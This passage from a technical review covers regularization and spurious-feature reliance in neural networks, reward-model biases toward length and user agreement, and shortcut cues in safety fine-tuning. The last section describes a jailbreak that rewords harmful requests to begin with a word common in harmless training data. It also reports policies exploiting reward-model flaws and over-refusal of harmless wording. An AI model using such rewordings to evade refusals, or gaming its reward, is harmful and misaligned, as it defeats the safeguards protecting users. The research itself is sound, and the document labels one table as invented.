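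Gradient noise does not stop a network from learning the shortcut first. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved their XOR result for small-batch SGD, and their network still learned the shortcut long before the core feature.

### Large learning rates

The modified loss also implies that a larger learning rate should reduce reliance on shortcuts. A larger rate may also leave the network with fewer features. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) found in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* that large steps push SGD toward sparse solutions even without an explicit regularizer.

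Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, measured both effects in the same networks. In their version of Colored MNIST, each digit has a typical color, except in 2.5% of the training pictures. They trained networks at different constant learning rates, without a weight penalty, until the networks classified every training picture correctly. They then tested the networks on pictures whose colors were unrelated to the digits. To measure compressibility, they deleted between 10% and 90% of a network's units and averaged the share of its test accuracy that it kept.

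Both measures rose with the learning rate. For ResNet18, test accuracy ranged from 68% to 92%, and the surviving share of accuracy from 25% to 77%. Fully connected networks gained much less, with accuracies between 73% and 76%. In a pretrained vision transformer on CelebA, worst-group accuracy ranged from 41% to 48%.

The networks that needed fewer units therefore relied less on the shortcut. This is evidence against the idea that simplifying a network generally makes it more dependent on spurious cues. However, a network that needs few units may still use many cues. The gains in accuracy and compressibility also appeared at lower learning rates than the gain in activation sparsity, so sparsity probably did not cause the robustness.

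Barsbey and colleagues explain the robustness by how quickly the network's outputs grow. Early in training, the network follows the shortcut and misclassifies the exceptions. Large learning rates make the outputs grow fast, so these mistakes become very confident, and the usual classification loss is high for confident mistakes. Suppose the network scores the shortcut's class k higher than the other class on every picture. Exceptions that make up 2.5% of the data then contribute about 10% of the loss at k = 1 and 95% at k = 5. The resulting updates push the network strongly away from the shortcut, somewhat as if the experimenter had given the exceptions more weight. In their ResNet18 runs, test accuracy correlated strongly with the exceptions' peak share of the loss during training.

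Weight decay could weaken or strengthen this effect. It limits the growth of the outputs, which would make the mistakes on exceptions less confident. But in normalized networks it also keeps the effective learning rate high, as Zhang and colleagues showed, and so preserves gradient noise. These opposing effects could explain why light decay sometimes helped in the benchmark sweeps while heavy decay hurt.

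Barsbey and colleagues varied other settings of ResNet18, including an L2 penalty. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy in each sweep. The shortcut is a second, brighter digit in Double MNIST and a digit attached to a CIFAR-10 photograph in MNIST-CIFAR. Adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM) is a variant of a method described below.

| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | Double MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR |
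|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 72.3–92.2% | 88.1–96.4% | 24.3–47.5% |
| Batch size | 68.4–90.3% | 85.4–96.6% | 26.0–46.2% |
| L1 penalty | 72.9–90.3% | 87.6–95.9% | 24.7–46.1% |
| L2 penalty | 71.7–89.7% | 86.8–97.1% | 24.2–47.1% |
| ASAM | 68.7–91.0% | 85.7–95.8% | 26.3–34.1% |
| L2 penalty at a large learning rate | 92.2–94.3% | 96.7–97.8% | 46.9–48.3% |

The L2 results are some of the clearest evidence that weight decay can reduce reliance on a shortcut. Networks trained with a small learning rate and no penalty scored about 68% to 72% on Colored MNIST, while those with the best L2 setting reached 89.7%. No L2 strength between 0.0001 and 0.05 gave scores much below those of the unpenalized networks on any of the three datasets. The ranges do not show which strength worked best.

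These results may differ from those of Sagawa and colleagues because the networks here still fitted their training data, whereas in that study a strong penalty left most of the waterbirds on land misclassified. If the L2 runs also continued until every training picture was classified correctly, the networks had to fit the exceptions too. Memorizing them would have raised the penalty, and learning the digit's shape may have raised it less.

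### Penalizing the outputs

Large learning rates make the network's outputs grow quickly, but a method that keeps the outputs small can also reduce reliance on shortcuts. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) proposed this method in *Gradient Starvation* to address a problem that arises when one feature is enough to classify the training data. Once the network uses that feature to classify examples confidently, those examples produce almost no gradient for learning other features, as in the XOR task.

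By their definition, feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 in the data weakens the trained network's response to feature 2. They prove that this happens in very wide networks, which behave almost linearly in their weights, when the two features differ in strength and their learning is coupled. The loss in that proof already includes an L2 penalty on the weights.

Their demonstration uses two classes of points that form interlocking crescents. In one version, no straight line separates the classes, and a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. In the other, a slight shift of the points opens a narrow straight gap between the classes, and the network separates them almost entirely by the horizontal coordinate, with a boundary very close to the points. Weight decay, dropout, batch normalization, Adam and longer training did not restore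 the curved boundary.

The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the output ŷ:

log(1 + exp(−yŷ)) + (κ/2)ŷ²

Here κ is the strength of this penalty, and λ is the strength of weight decay. With the penalty, the loss is lowest at the same value of yŷ for every example, about 3.4 when κ = 0.01, so becoming more confident than that on an easy example increases the loss. On the four-point dataset, the only solution that gives every example this value has a core weight of 3.4 and a spurious weight of zero. An L2 penalty of λ = 0.001 on the same data left the spurious weight at 27% of the core weight. The κ penalty's advantage can disappear if a network can memorize the exceptions, because the network can then reach the same outputs in many ways, including through the shortcut.

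Pezeshki and colleagues tested the method on another version of Colored MNIST, with two training sets in which color agreed with the label 90% and 80% of the time. In the test data, it agreed only 10% of the time. Because of label noise, the best possible accuracy was 75%.

| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 68.4% |
| Invariant risk minimization, which needs the two training sets kept separate | 67.1% |
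| ERM on gray digits | 73.0% |

The network trained with spectral decoupling still used color. On blank images with only the misleading color, it scored 9.4%, the same as with ERM. But its predictions from color were less confident, so the digit's shape could usually override them. The network used more features and relied less on the spurious one, which is the opposite of what weight decay is suspected of doing. The authors chose the penalty's strength with access to the test data, so they present the result only as an indication of how much control the method can give.

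On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This experiment used a variant of the penalty that pulls the outputs toward a nonzero target, with a separate strength and target for each class, so some of the gain may come from predicting "blond" more often. Lim and colleagues later showed that the decision boundary under a very strong output penalty can still depend on the shortcut.

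### Dropout

Dropout switches off random units, so the network cannot depend on any single one. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), dropping half of the hidden units and a fifth of the inputs while fine-tuning a pretrained digit classifier reduced its test errors from about 118 to 92, without weight decay.

In linear regression, dropout on the inputs spreads weight over correlated features, as an L2 penalty does. If training drops each input with probability p and scales up the rest to compensate, the expected squared error gains the term

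(p/(1 − p)) × Σ w_j²s_j²

where s_j is the scale of feature j. Unlike an L2 penalty, this term depends on each feature's contribution, w_j·s_j, so features with a larger scale have no advantage. In the two-cue example with p = 0.5, the core feature contributes 0.37 and the spurious one 0.28 at any scale. Weight decay at λ = 1 gave contributions of 0.21 and 0.64 when the spurious feature had three times the scale. Dropout therefore removes one reason to favor the shortcut, but it still gives weight to a shortcut that the unpenalized model would ignore.

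Zhang and Bottou (2024), in *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout*, argue that using redundant features helps when some of them fail in new data. They also point out that dropout and L2 penalties are no longer similar in deep networks, where an L2 penalty on the inner layers encourages sparse representations. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained image classifiers with 90% dropout on the last hidden layer. Each of their four datasets has four parts that differ in style or setting, such as photographs and sketches. They trained on three parts and tested on the fourth.

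With ResNet50, dropout raised average accuracy on the unseen parts from 72.0% to 74.0%. Combining the outputs of several networks, or averaging their weights, gave at most 72.9%. Dropout helped most on photographs of wild animals in new settings, where accuracy rose from 51.0% to 53.9%. With a large vision transformer, dropout raised average accuracy by only 0.9 points.

The benefit of high dropout depended on what the network had learned before fine-tuning. When Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet50 from random weights, the best dropout rate was close to zero, and rates above 50% hurt performance. For a network with simpler pretraining, the gain was 0.6 points instead of 2.0. They conclude that high dropout makes a network use features it already has but makes it hard to learn new ones.

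These experiments do not measure how much a network relies on a particular shortcut or how many features it uses. A network that relies on many features will do better if most of them still predict the label after the data changes, but it can do worse if most of the added features are spurious.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. Each step first moves the weights a short distance r in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

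w ← w − η∇L(w + r∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖)

Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) found that sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) helps networks encode several features at once (*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*). They trained networks with either SGD or SAM, then used last-layer retraining to test how well the networks had encoded each feature.

| Feature to detect | Error with SGD | Error with SAM |
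|---|---|---|
| CelebA, hair color | 10.9% | 8.7% |
| CelebA, gender | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds, bird | 11.7% | 7.8% |
| Waterbirds, background | 21.8% | 19.7% |

SAM improved the encoding of both the core and the spurious features, although the improvement for the Waterbirds background was about as large as the variation between runs.

Springer and colleagues traced the effect in an artificial task where either of two features predicts the label perfectly, one with a straight boundary and the other with a spiral. SGD learned the easy feature and represented the spiral poorly. SAM's short move that raises the loss mainly weakens the final layer's use of the easy feature, so the network computes its gradient as if that feature were less helpful. This gives more weight to examples that the spiral feature does not yet fit and makes the network learn the spiral feature faster relative to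 the easy one. Either effect alone improved the spiral feature, and together they matched SAM's full gain.

SAM can also reduce the rank of the hidden layers. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues, 2023) measured rank as the number of independent directions needed to explain 99% of the variation in a layer. SAM lowered this number from 680 to 617 in the last layer of one vision transformer, and from 387 to 250 halfway through a larger one. Forcing the rank down directly did not improve generalization. A layer can have lower rank and still encode both features better, because two features need only a few directions.

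Springer and colleagues measured only what networks encode. The ASAM sweeps of Barsbey and colleagues come closer to measuring what networks rely on. The best ASAM setting raised accuracy by about 20 points on Colored MNIST and by about 8 points on MNIST-CIFAR. Large learning rates raised accuracy on MNIST-CIFAR by more than 20 points.

### Penalties that need to know the shortcut

All the methods above are designed to treat every feature alike. Other penalties target the shortcut directly, but someone must first identify it. Hong and colleagues exempted expert-marked core features from the penalty, and the R3 method of Ghitu and colleagues needs a mask of the irrelevant pixels.

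Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, use group labels instead. Their method, SCER, averages the last hidden layer's activations within each group, such as waterbirds on land. Differences between groups with the same bird but different backgrounds give a spurious direction, Δ_spur. Differences between groups with the same background but different birds give a core direction, Δ_core. The training loss is

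worst-group loss + a·R(Δ_spur) − b·R(Δ_core)

Here a and b are tuned strengths, and R combines the size of a difference with how closely the final layer's weights align with it. The loss rewards the network for using the core direction and penalizes it for using the spurious one.

The paper's definition of these directions may be flawed. It takes the absolute value of each difference before averaging, so a difference of (1, −1) becomes (1, 1). A final layer with weights (1, −1) would rely fully on that spurious difference, but its alignment with the computed direction would be zero if the activations were uncorrelated and had equal variance.

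SCER nevertheless had the best worst-group accuracy in the paper's comparison on Waterbirds, at 91.2%, against 78.6% for group DRO and 69.1% for ERM. On CelebA, the respective figures were 91.4%, 89.0% and 62.6%. Like group DRO, SCER trains on the worst-group loss, so its lead over group DRO is a better estimate of the penalty's effect than its lead over ERM. On Waterbirds, even the lead over group DRO may overstate that effect, because Sagawa and colleagues had already tuned group DRO to between 84.6% and 90.5%.

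The comparison includes Wen and colleagues' ElRep, which penalizes large activations in the last hidden layer. On MetaShift, another set of photographs, ElRep's accuracy in the worst group was 72.1%, ten points below ERM's. On a colored version of MNIST, it was 46.5%, above ERM's 30.9% but below SCER's 73.6%.

SCER needs a label for the spurious attribute on every training example, so it cannot help with a shortcut that nobody has noticed. Weight decay doesn't need these labels, but it cannot distinguish the bird from the background. Someone who has the labels could use group DRO or last-layer retraining instead of a special penalty.

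### Comparison of the regularizers

In this table, "features" covers several different measurements, because few experiments count the cues that a network uses.

| Regularizer | Effect on number of features | Effect on spurious reliance | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Adds cues in linear regression; lowers rank in many deep networks | Heavy decay often increases it under ERM; lighter decay sometimes reduces it | Theory, planted shortcuts, benchmarks |
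| Small batches | No count in the shortcut experiments | Reduces it, most clearly on Waterbirds and CivilComments | Linear theory, planted shortcuts, benchmarks |
| Large learning rates | Networks need fewer units | Reduces it | Mainly planted shortcuts |
| Spectral decoupling | Network uses more features | Reduces it, with tuning on test data in the clearest case | Theory for very wide networks, planted shortcut, CelebA |
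| Very large dropout | Spreads weight in linear models; no count in deep networks | No direct test; higher accuracy on new kinds of images | Linear theory, fine-tuning experiments |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | Lowers rank but improves encoding of both features | Reduces it with planted shortcuts | Tests of hidden layers, planted shortcuts |
| SCER | No count | Reduces it, given group labels | Theory, planted shortcut, benchmarks |

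## Reward models

After pretraining a language model, developers often train a reward model to score answers, using pairs of answers to the same prompt with the better one labeled. They then train the language model, now called the policy, to write answers that score highly. If longer answers usually win in the labeled pairs, length predicts the label, but it may stop predicting quality once the policy starts padding its answers. Training the policy can therefore cause the change in the data that exposes a shortcut. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and the policy exploited this until its training collapsed.

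### A classifier of answer pairs

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability that one answer is better. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, y⁺ for the better answer and y⁻ for the worse one. The loss on a pair is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the better answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13.

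This is the logistic loss from the earlier sections. If the score is a weighted sum of features, w·φ(x, y), then the difference in scores is w·(φ⁺ − φ⁻), and the reward model is a linear classifier whose input is the difference between the two answers' features. If it can rank every training pair correctly, the earlier results about maximum margins and memorized exceptions apply. Here the exceptions to the length shortcut are the pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred.

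The shortcut here, answer length, is weaker than in most of the earlier examples. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a finding that the longer answer wins 56–63% of the time in open preference datasets. At 60%, the correlation between being longer and winning is only 0.2. But the core feature, answer quality, is also an imperfect predictor of the labels. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20–30% of human preference labels are noise. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, even a perfect measure of quality has a correlation of only 0.5 with them.

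Length can predict the labels for two reasons, and the effect of weight decay depends on which one applies. If good answers merely tend to be longer and the model has a good measure of quality, length is like the spurious feature in the two-cue regression, which got weight only under a penalty. If the people who label the pairs like long answers for their own sake, length predicts the label even between equally good answers, so it helps the model predict labels at any λ, including zero.

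### Length, formatting and agreement with the user

RM-Bench, a test for reward models, separates style from correctness. Each answer has a short version, a detailed plain-text version, and a detailed Markdown version. The correct answer has a richer style than the wrong one in Easy pairs, the same style in Normal pairs, and a plainer style in Hard pairs. Wang and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on a public preference dataset. The other scores in the table come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

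| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 70.5% | 74.2% | 49.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The Gemma model preferred the wrong answer in most of the Hard pairs, scoring below the 50% expected from random guessing. The two eight-billion-parameter Skywork models differ by 37 points on those pairs. The newer one was trained on 26 million carefully selected pairs, which suggests that training data can matter a great deal, although other parts of the training method may also have changed.

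In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for several other cues. To test for length, they compared the models' scores for a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem and a correct one, which was either concise (about 171 words) or padded (about 477 words). An older model based on DeBERTa favored the padded answers. Several newer models scored the wrong answer above the correct one more often when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

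All five models also rewarded agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a model judged correctly without a suggestion from the user, then added a wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models then scored the user's wrong answer higher than the correct one in 24% to 63% of cases. They also penalized expressions of uncertainty. Opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average.

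A reward model's preference for agreement can sometimes be read directly from its weights. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a linear reward model to scores on explicit behaviors, including sycophancy, or flattering agreement. With preference labels from a Gemma model, the weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the written principles behind those labels discourage sycophancy. With labels from two other models, the weight was near zero or negative.

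### Weight decay in published recipes

No published study appears to have varied weight decay in reward-model training and measured how much the model relied on length, formatting or agreement. *RewardBench 2* (2025) trained many reward models, but varied the learning rate, number of epochs, base model and data. Any claim that weight decay makes reward models more biased is therefore an inference from other kinds of network.

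Weight decay values in recent reward model recipes differ by a factor of 10,000. With AdamW, *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) uses 0.00001, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses 0.001, and *AdaJudge* (2026) uses 0.1. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), whose experiments include a group of reward models, sets λ to one divided by the square root of the number of training examples, or 0.01 for 10,000 examples. Other recipes don't report a value. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, lists the batch size, learning rate, optimizer and number of epochs for its 72-billion-parameter reward model, but no weight decay. An unreported value may not be zero, because PyTorch's AdamW applies 0.01 by default.

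All these weight decay values are probably too small to matter much. Aouad and colleagues' largest run had 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, so decay alone would shrink a weight by 0.0005%. Even the decay of 0.1 in *AdaJudge* shrinks weights by at most 0.4% per thousand steps. In the benchmark sweeps, decay clearly hurt BERT only at strengths that would have shrunk each pretrained weight by more than half.

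Short training may affect which cues a reward model uses more than weight decay does. *RLBFF* (2025) trains its pairwise model for one epoch because such models tend to overfit after that, and *Nemotron-Cascade* also found one epoch best. In *RewardBench 2*, however, eight of the 18 best models were trained for two. Stopping early lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, and training for one epoch could likewise leave a reward model with the cues it learns first. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens with length or agreement either.

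### Regularizers that researchers have tested

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model with a new output layer. Training that randomly initialized layer can distort the pretrained features beneath it. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues kept the original output layer alongside the new one and minimized

(1 − α) × pairwise loss + α × text-generation loss

With α = 0.01, the second term pushes the hidden layers to stay useful for writing the better answer. The table gives accuracies for a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. The last two columns are for datasets with different kinds of prompts and answers.

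| Training pairs | Text-generation loss | Held-out pairs, same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | no | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | yes | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | no | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | yes | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

The gains were largest on HHH-Alignment, one of the two new datasets. Yang and colleagues also used the reward models to choose among up to 405 answers per prompt, a method called best-of-n, and scored the chosen answers with a separate "gold" reward model instead of human raters. With seven-billion-parameter reward models, the chosen answers reached a gold score of 1.5 with the text-generation loss and 0.5 without it. When they trained a policy with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, the standard reward model's scores kept rising while the gold scores fell, whereas both rose with the text-generation loss.

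This regularizer preserves pretrained features, so its success is consistent with the MultiNLI results, where heavy weight decay may have done harm by erasing those features. But Yang and colleagues did not measure reliance on length or agreement, so the improvement could come from other cues.

*InfoRM* (2024) tries to make the reward model keep less information. It passes each answer through a noisy bottleneck, S, and maximizes

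log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) − β × KL(p(S), ψ), with the last term added up over both answers

The KL term measures how far the contents of the bottleneck depart from a fixed distribution ψ. Information that does not help predict the preference only raises the penalty, so the model should drop it. If ψ is a standard normal distribution, the penalty grows with the squared size of the signal in the bottleneck and not with the size of the weights, so a feature gains no advantage from having a large scale. But length does help predict the labels, and it takes up little room because it is a single number. A bottleneck could therefore discard subtle signs of quality before length. *InfoRM* and a later version, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), nevertheless report less exploitation of the reward model during policy training, so the method may remove other cues that policies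 exploit.

Other methods target length directly. *ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two output heads, one for length and one for quality, and trains the policy on the quality head alone. This improved the trade-off between answer quality and verbosity under two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and ReMax. Accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs is a poor test of such a method, because length also helps predict the preferred answer in those pairs, so ignoring it can lower accuracy.

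Fein and colleagues corrected finished reward models without retraining them. They found the direction p in the last hidden layer that separates padded from concise answers, and removed it from each activation h:

h − (p·h)p

Average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. In best-of-64 selection on mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The same approach failed for agreement with the user. Removing the agreement direction also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right, or had other drawbacks. So a repair near the output can work for length, much as last-layer retraining did on the image benchmarks, but agreement seems to be entangled with useful features.

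Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use causal reasoning or altered examples. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct the prompt's intent from the answer, and used the decoder's error to regularize the reward model. Padding and flattery fit almost any prompt, so they should help little with the reconstruction. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. Best-of-n selection also chose shorter answers that won more often in length-adjusted comparisons. *reWordBench* (2025) trained reward models to give similar scores to paraphrases. This roughly halved the accuracy they lost when RewardBench's harder chat questions were reworded. Policies aligned with these models won up to 59% of comparisons against policies aligned with a standard reward model.

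Wang and colleagues instead reweighted the training pairs. They estimated how each pair affected the model's loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits, then gave more weight to pairs that should raise Hard accuracy while lowering Easy accuracy. After retraining, Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% and Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. They did not train a policy against the new model.

After one bias is removed from a reward model, a policy trained on it can still learn to exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty on answer length. Its answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. They also proved that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether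 a correction succeeded or moved the problem to another cue, because the trained policy writes answers unlike those in the set. They reviewed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to tell which had happened.

### How to test weight decay in a reward model

A practitioner could test the effect of weight decay directly with a small set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known for reasons other than style, such as answers to mathematics problems that can be checked.

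1. Split the test pairs by whether the better answer is longer or shorter. The second group is usually the harder one, but report both, since some newer reward models penalize length.
2. Choose values of λ by the total decay, which is λ times the learning rate, summed over all steps. With 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, a λ of 20 shrinks the weights by about 10%. A sweep from 0 to 0.1 would show almost nothing.
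3. Keep the optimizer, learning rate, data order and number of steps the same, and train several runs with different random seeds at each λ.
4. Record the loss on a fixed sample of training pairs, and compare checkpoints at which it is equal.
5. Compare accuracy on the harder group, then let each reward model choose among new answers from at least two policies. Check the length, confidence, correctness and agreement of the chosen answers.

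The target loss in step 4 should be well below what a model can reach using only which answer is longer, so that the model has to use other cues. When the longer answer wins 60% of the time, a model using only length can reach a loss of 0.67. Some synthetic datasets need a much lower target. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), which pairs answers from a larger Qwen model with answers from a smaller one, the preferred answer is longer in 82% of pairs, so a model using only length can reach a loss of 0.48.

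The effect of weight decay also depends on which weights it shrinks. In full fine-tuning, it shrinks the pretrained weights, which could lower accuracy on both groups. Many developers instead use LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small low-rank change to them. Decay then pulls the model back toward its pretrained state, so a weight decay sweep with LoRA measures a different effect from one with full fine-tuning.

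The figures in this table are invented, to illustrate how the results might look.

| Total decay | Better answer longer | Better answer shorter | All pairs, if 60% have a longer better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 62% | 72.8% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 57% | 73.8% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 48% | 70.8% |

With 400 pairs in the harder group and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/400), or about 2.4 points, so a 3-point difference from one run is inconclusive. Accuracy also varies with the random seed. Across Wang and colleagues' five seeds, Hard accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 points for the ordinary model and 2.5 for the reweighted one. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, two runs with the same λ would typically differ by about 3 points. Averaging over more seeds reduces that noise but not the error from having only 400 pairs. Cutting the standard error to 1 point would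 take about 2,400 pairs.

### Choosing λ on biased validation pairs

In the invented table, ordinary validation accuracy is highest at a total decay of 0.1, although accuracy on the harder group is 5 points lower there than without decay. Validation pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, so they share the bias toward length. If the better answer is longer in 60% of validation pairs, a one-point gain on those pairs offsets a 1.5-point loss on the rest. If it is longer in 82%, the same gain offsets a loss of about 4.5 points.

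On a mixture of 60% Easy and 40% Hard pairs, Wang and colleagues' ordinary model would score 69.5% and their reweighted one 66.8%. A developer who used this mixture would therefore choose the ordinary model, even though it prefers the wrong answer in most Hard pairs. With equal numbers of Easy and Hard pairs, the two models would be almost tied. Bombari and Mondelli's theorem describes the same problem in linear regression, where the λ with the lowest ordinary test loss can lie in a range in which reliance on the spurious cue is still rising.

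Some selection rules allow even more decay. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes a small model that learns how much weight to give each of a set of safety rules. Its developers set weight decay to 0.05, the largest value that did not increase test error. If a test set shares a bias with the training data, this selection rule can allow a larger λ even when it worsens performance elsewhere, as long as gains from the spurious cue offset those losses.

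Ordinary validation scores can also fail to reveal problems that appear only when a policy optimizes the reward. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), small differences in validation loss did not predict which reward models a policy could exploit, and the model with the highest loss performed well under optimization. In *RewardBench 2*, benchmark accuracy had a 0.87 correlation with best-of-n results but predicted PPO results poorly, partly because PPO results depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same base model.

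It is better to choose the λ that gives the highest equally weighted average of the two length groups' accuracies, or the one that gives the highest accuracy on the worse group. Both rules require enough pairs in which the shorter answer is better, and a separate set of such pairs for the final measurement, because the chosen λ will partly reflect luck on the pairs used to choose it.

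## Safety fine-tuning of language models

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, using far fewer examples than pretraining. The starting weights already encode most of the model's knowledge, so it matters whether a penalty pulls the weights toward zero or toward their starting values.

### Toward zero or toward the starting model

In full fine-tuning, ordinary decay gradually erases the pretrained model. A penalty called L2-SP (for "starting point") shrinks the distance from the pretrained weights w₀ instead:

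Decay toward zero: w ← w − ηλw − η∇L(w)

L2-SP: w ← w − ηλ(w − w₀) − η∇L(w)

*Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) found L2-SP much more effective than the ordinary L2 penalty for fine-tuning image classifiers, even with early stopping.

Whether L2-SP reduces reliance on a spurious feature depends on the pretrained model. In the two-cue regression with equal scales, ordinary weight decay with λ = 0.1 gave a core weight of 0.725 and a spurious weight of 0.225. If the pretrained model uses only the core feature, L2-SP leaves these weights at 1 and 0 for every λ. If it uses only the spurious feature, L2-SP with λ = 0.1 gives both features a weight of 0.5, which is worse than ordinary weight decay.

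A third kind of penalty restrains the model's outputs instead of its weights. The penalty is λ_KL times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's next-word probabilities have moved from the original model's. A large change in the weights adds nothing to this penalty if the outputs stay the same. Developers often compute it only on the training prompts, so it restrains behavior on other prompts only indirectly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has a similar built-in penalty with strength β.

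### Decay on low-rank adapters

LoRA updates each pretrained matrix by adding a low-rank product BA of two thin matrices. Weight decay on A and B pulls the model toward its starting weights, as L2-SP does, but favors a different kind of update.

The earlier result for products of matrices implies that the smallest possible penalty on A and B for a given update is the update's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its channels' strengths.

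Weight decay on an adapter's factors favors updates with few channels. For example, an update with one channel of strength 1 and an update with four channels of strength 0.5 have the same sum of squared entries, so L2-SP penalizes them equally. Decay on the factors gives the first a penalty of 1 and the second a penalty of 2. With 64 equal channels and the same sum of squares, the penalty would be 8.

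*LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (2024) and *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (2025) both state this equivalence for LoRA. But *GPart* (2026) points out that the penalty on any particular A and B is only an upper bound on the size of the update, and equals it when A and B are balanced. LoRA usually starts with B at zero and A at random values, so a short run with weak decay may end long before A and B balance.

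The effect appears in practice. *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 with LoRA on Shakespeare for 500 steps and found that stronger weight decay lowered the ratio of the updates' nuclear norm to their Frobenius norm. This ratio is 1 for the single channel above and 2 for the four channels.

An update in few directions can still use many cues, as the earlier sections showed for rank in general. A single direction could make a model refuse all harmful requests, or all requests that begin with a certain word.

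### Surface cues in safety training

Some safety-trained models respond to the opening word of a request. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studies models that answer questions about images and were trained on data from VLGuard, a collection of harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with answers. One word began more than 80% of the harmless requests, and another opening word appeared only in harmful ones.

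Chen and colleagues reworded harmful test requests to begin with a word that was common in harmless ones. The fine-tuned model refused nearly all the original requests, but a single rewording produced a harmful answer in 29% of cases. With three or more attempts per request, the rate exceeded 50%. Paraphrases without that opening word remained ineffective, so the word was responsible, rather than rewording in general. The reverse change made the model refuse harmless requests.

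Safety training data contain few harmful requests with harmless-looking openings, just as the Waterbirds dataset contains few waterbirds on land. A model can therefore fit almost all of the examples without judging the content of the requests. Chen and colleagues reduced the problem with machine unlearning, which removes harmful knowledge without training the model to link requests to refusals. Unlearning lowered the success rate of attacks by up to 60% and unnecessary refusals by more than 84%.

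Text-only models can also refuse because of harmless wording. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) used four versions of each of 100 harmless requests, worded to make refusal progressively more likely. The same harmless answer suited all four versions of a request. Before any further fine-tuning, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four sets, respectively. These rates show how much wording can matter, but not how often ordinary users meet a refusal, because the wordings were chosen for their effect.

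Weight decay would encourage such cues if responding to the opening word took a smaller change to the weights than responding to the content. An opening word is easy to detect, but a pretrained model may also represent harmful content clearly, so connecting that content to a refusal may take only a small change too. Which change is smaller depends on what the model learned in pretraining, as it did for the pretrained bird classifiers.

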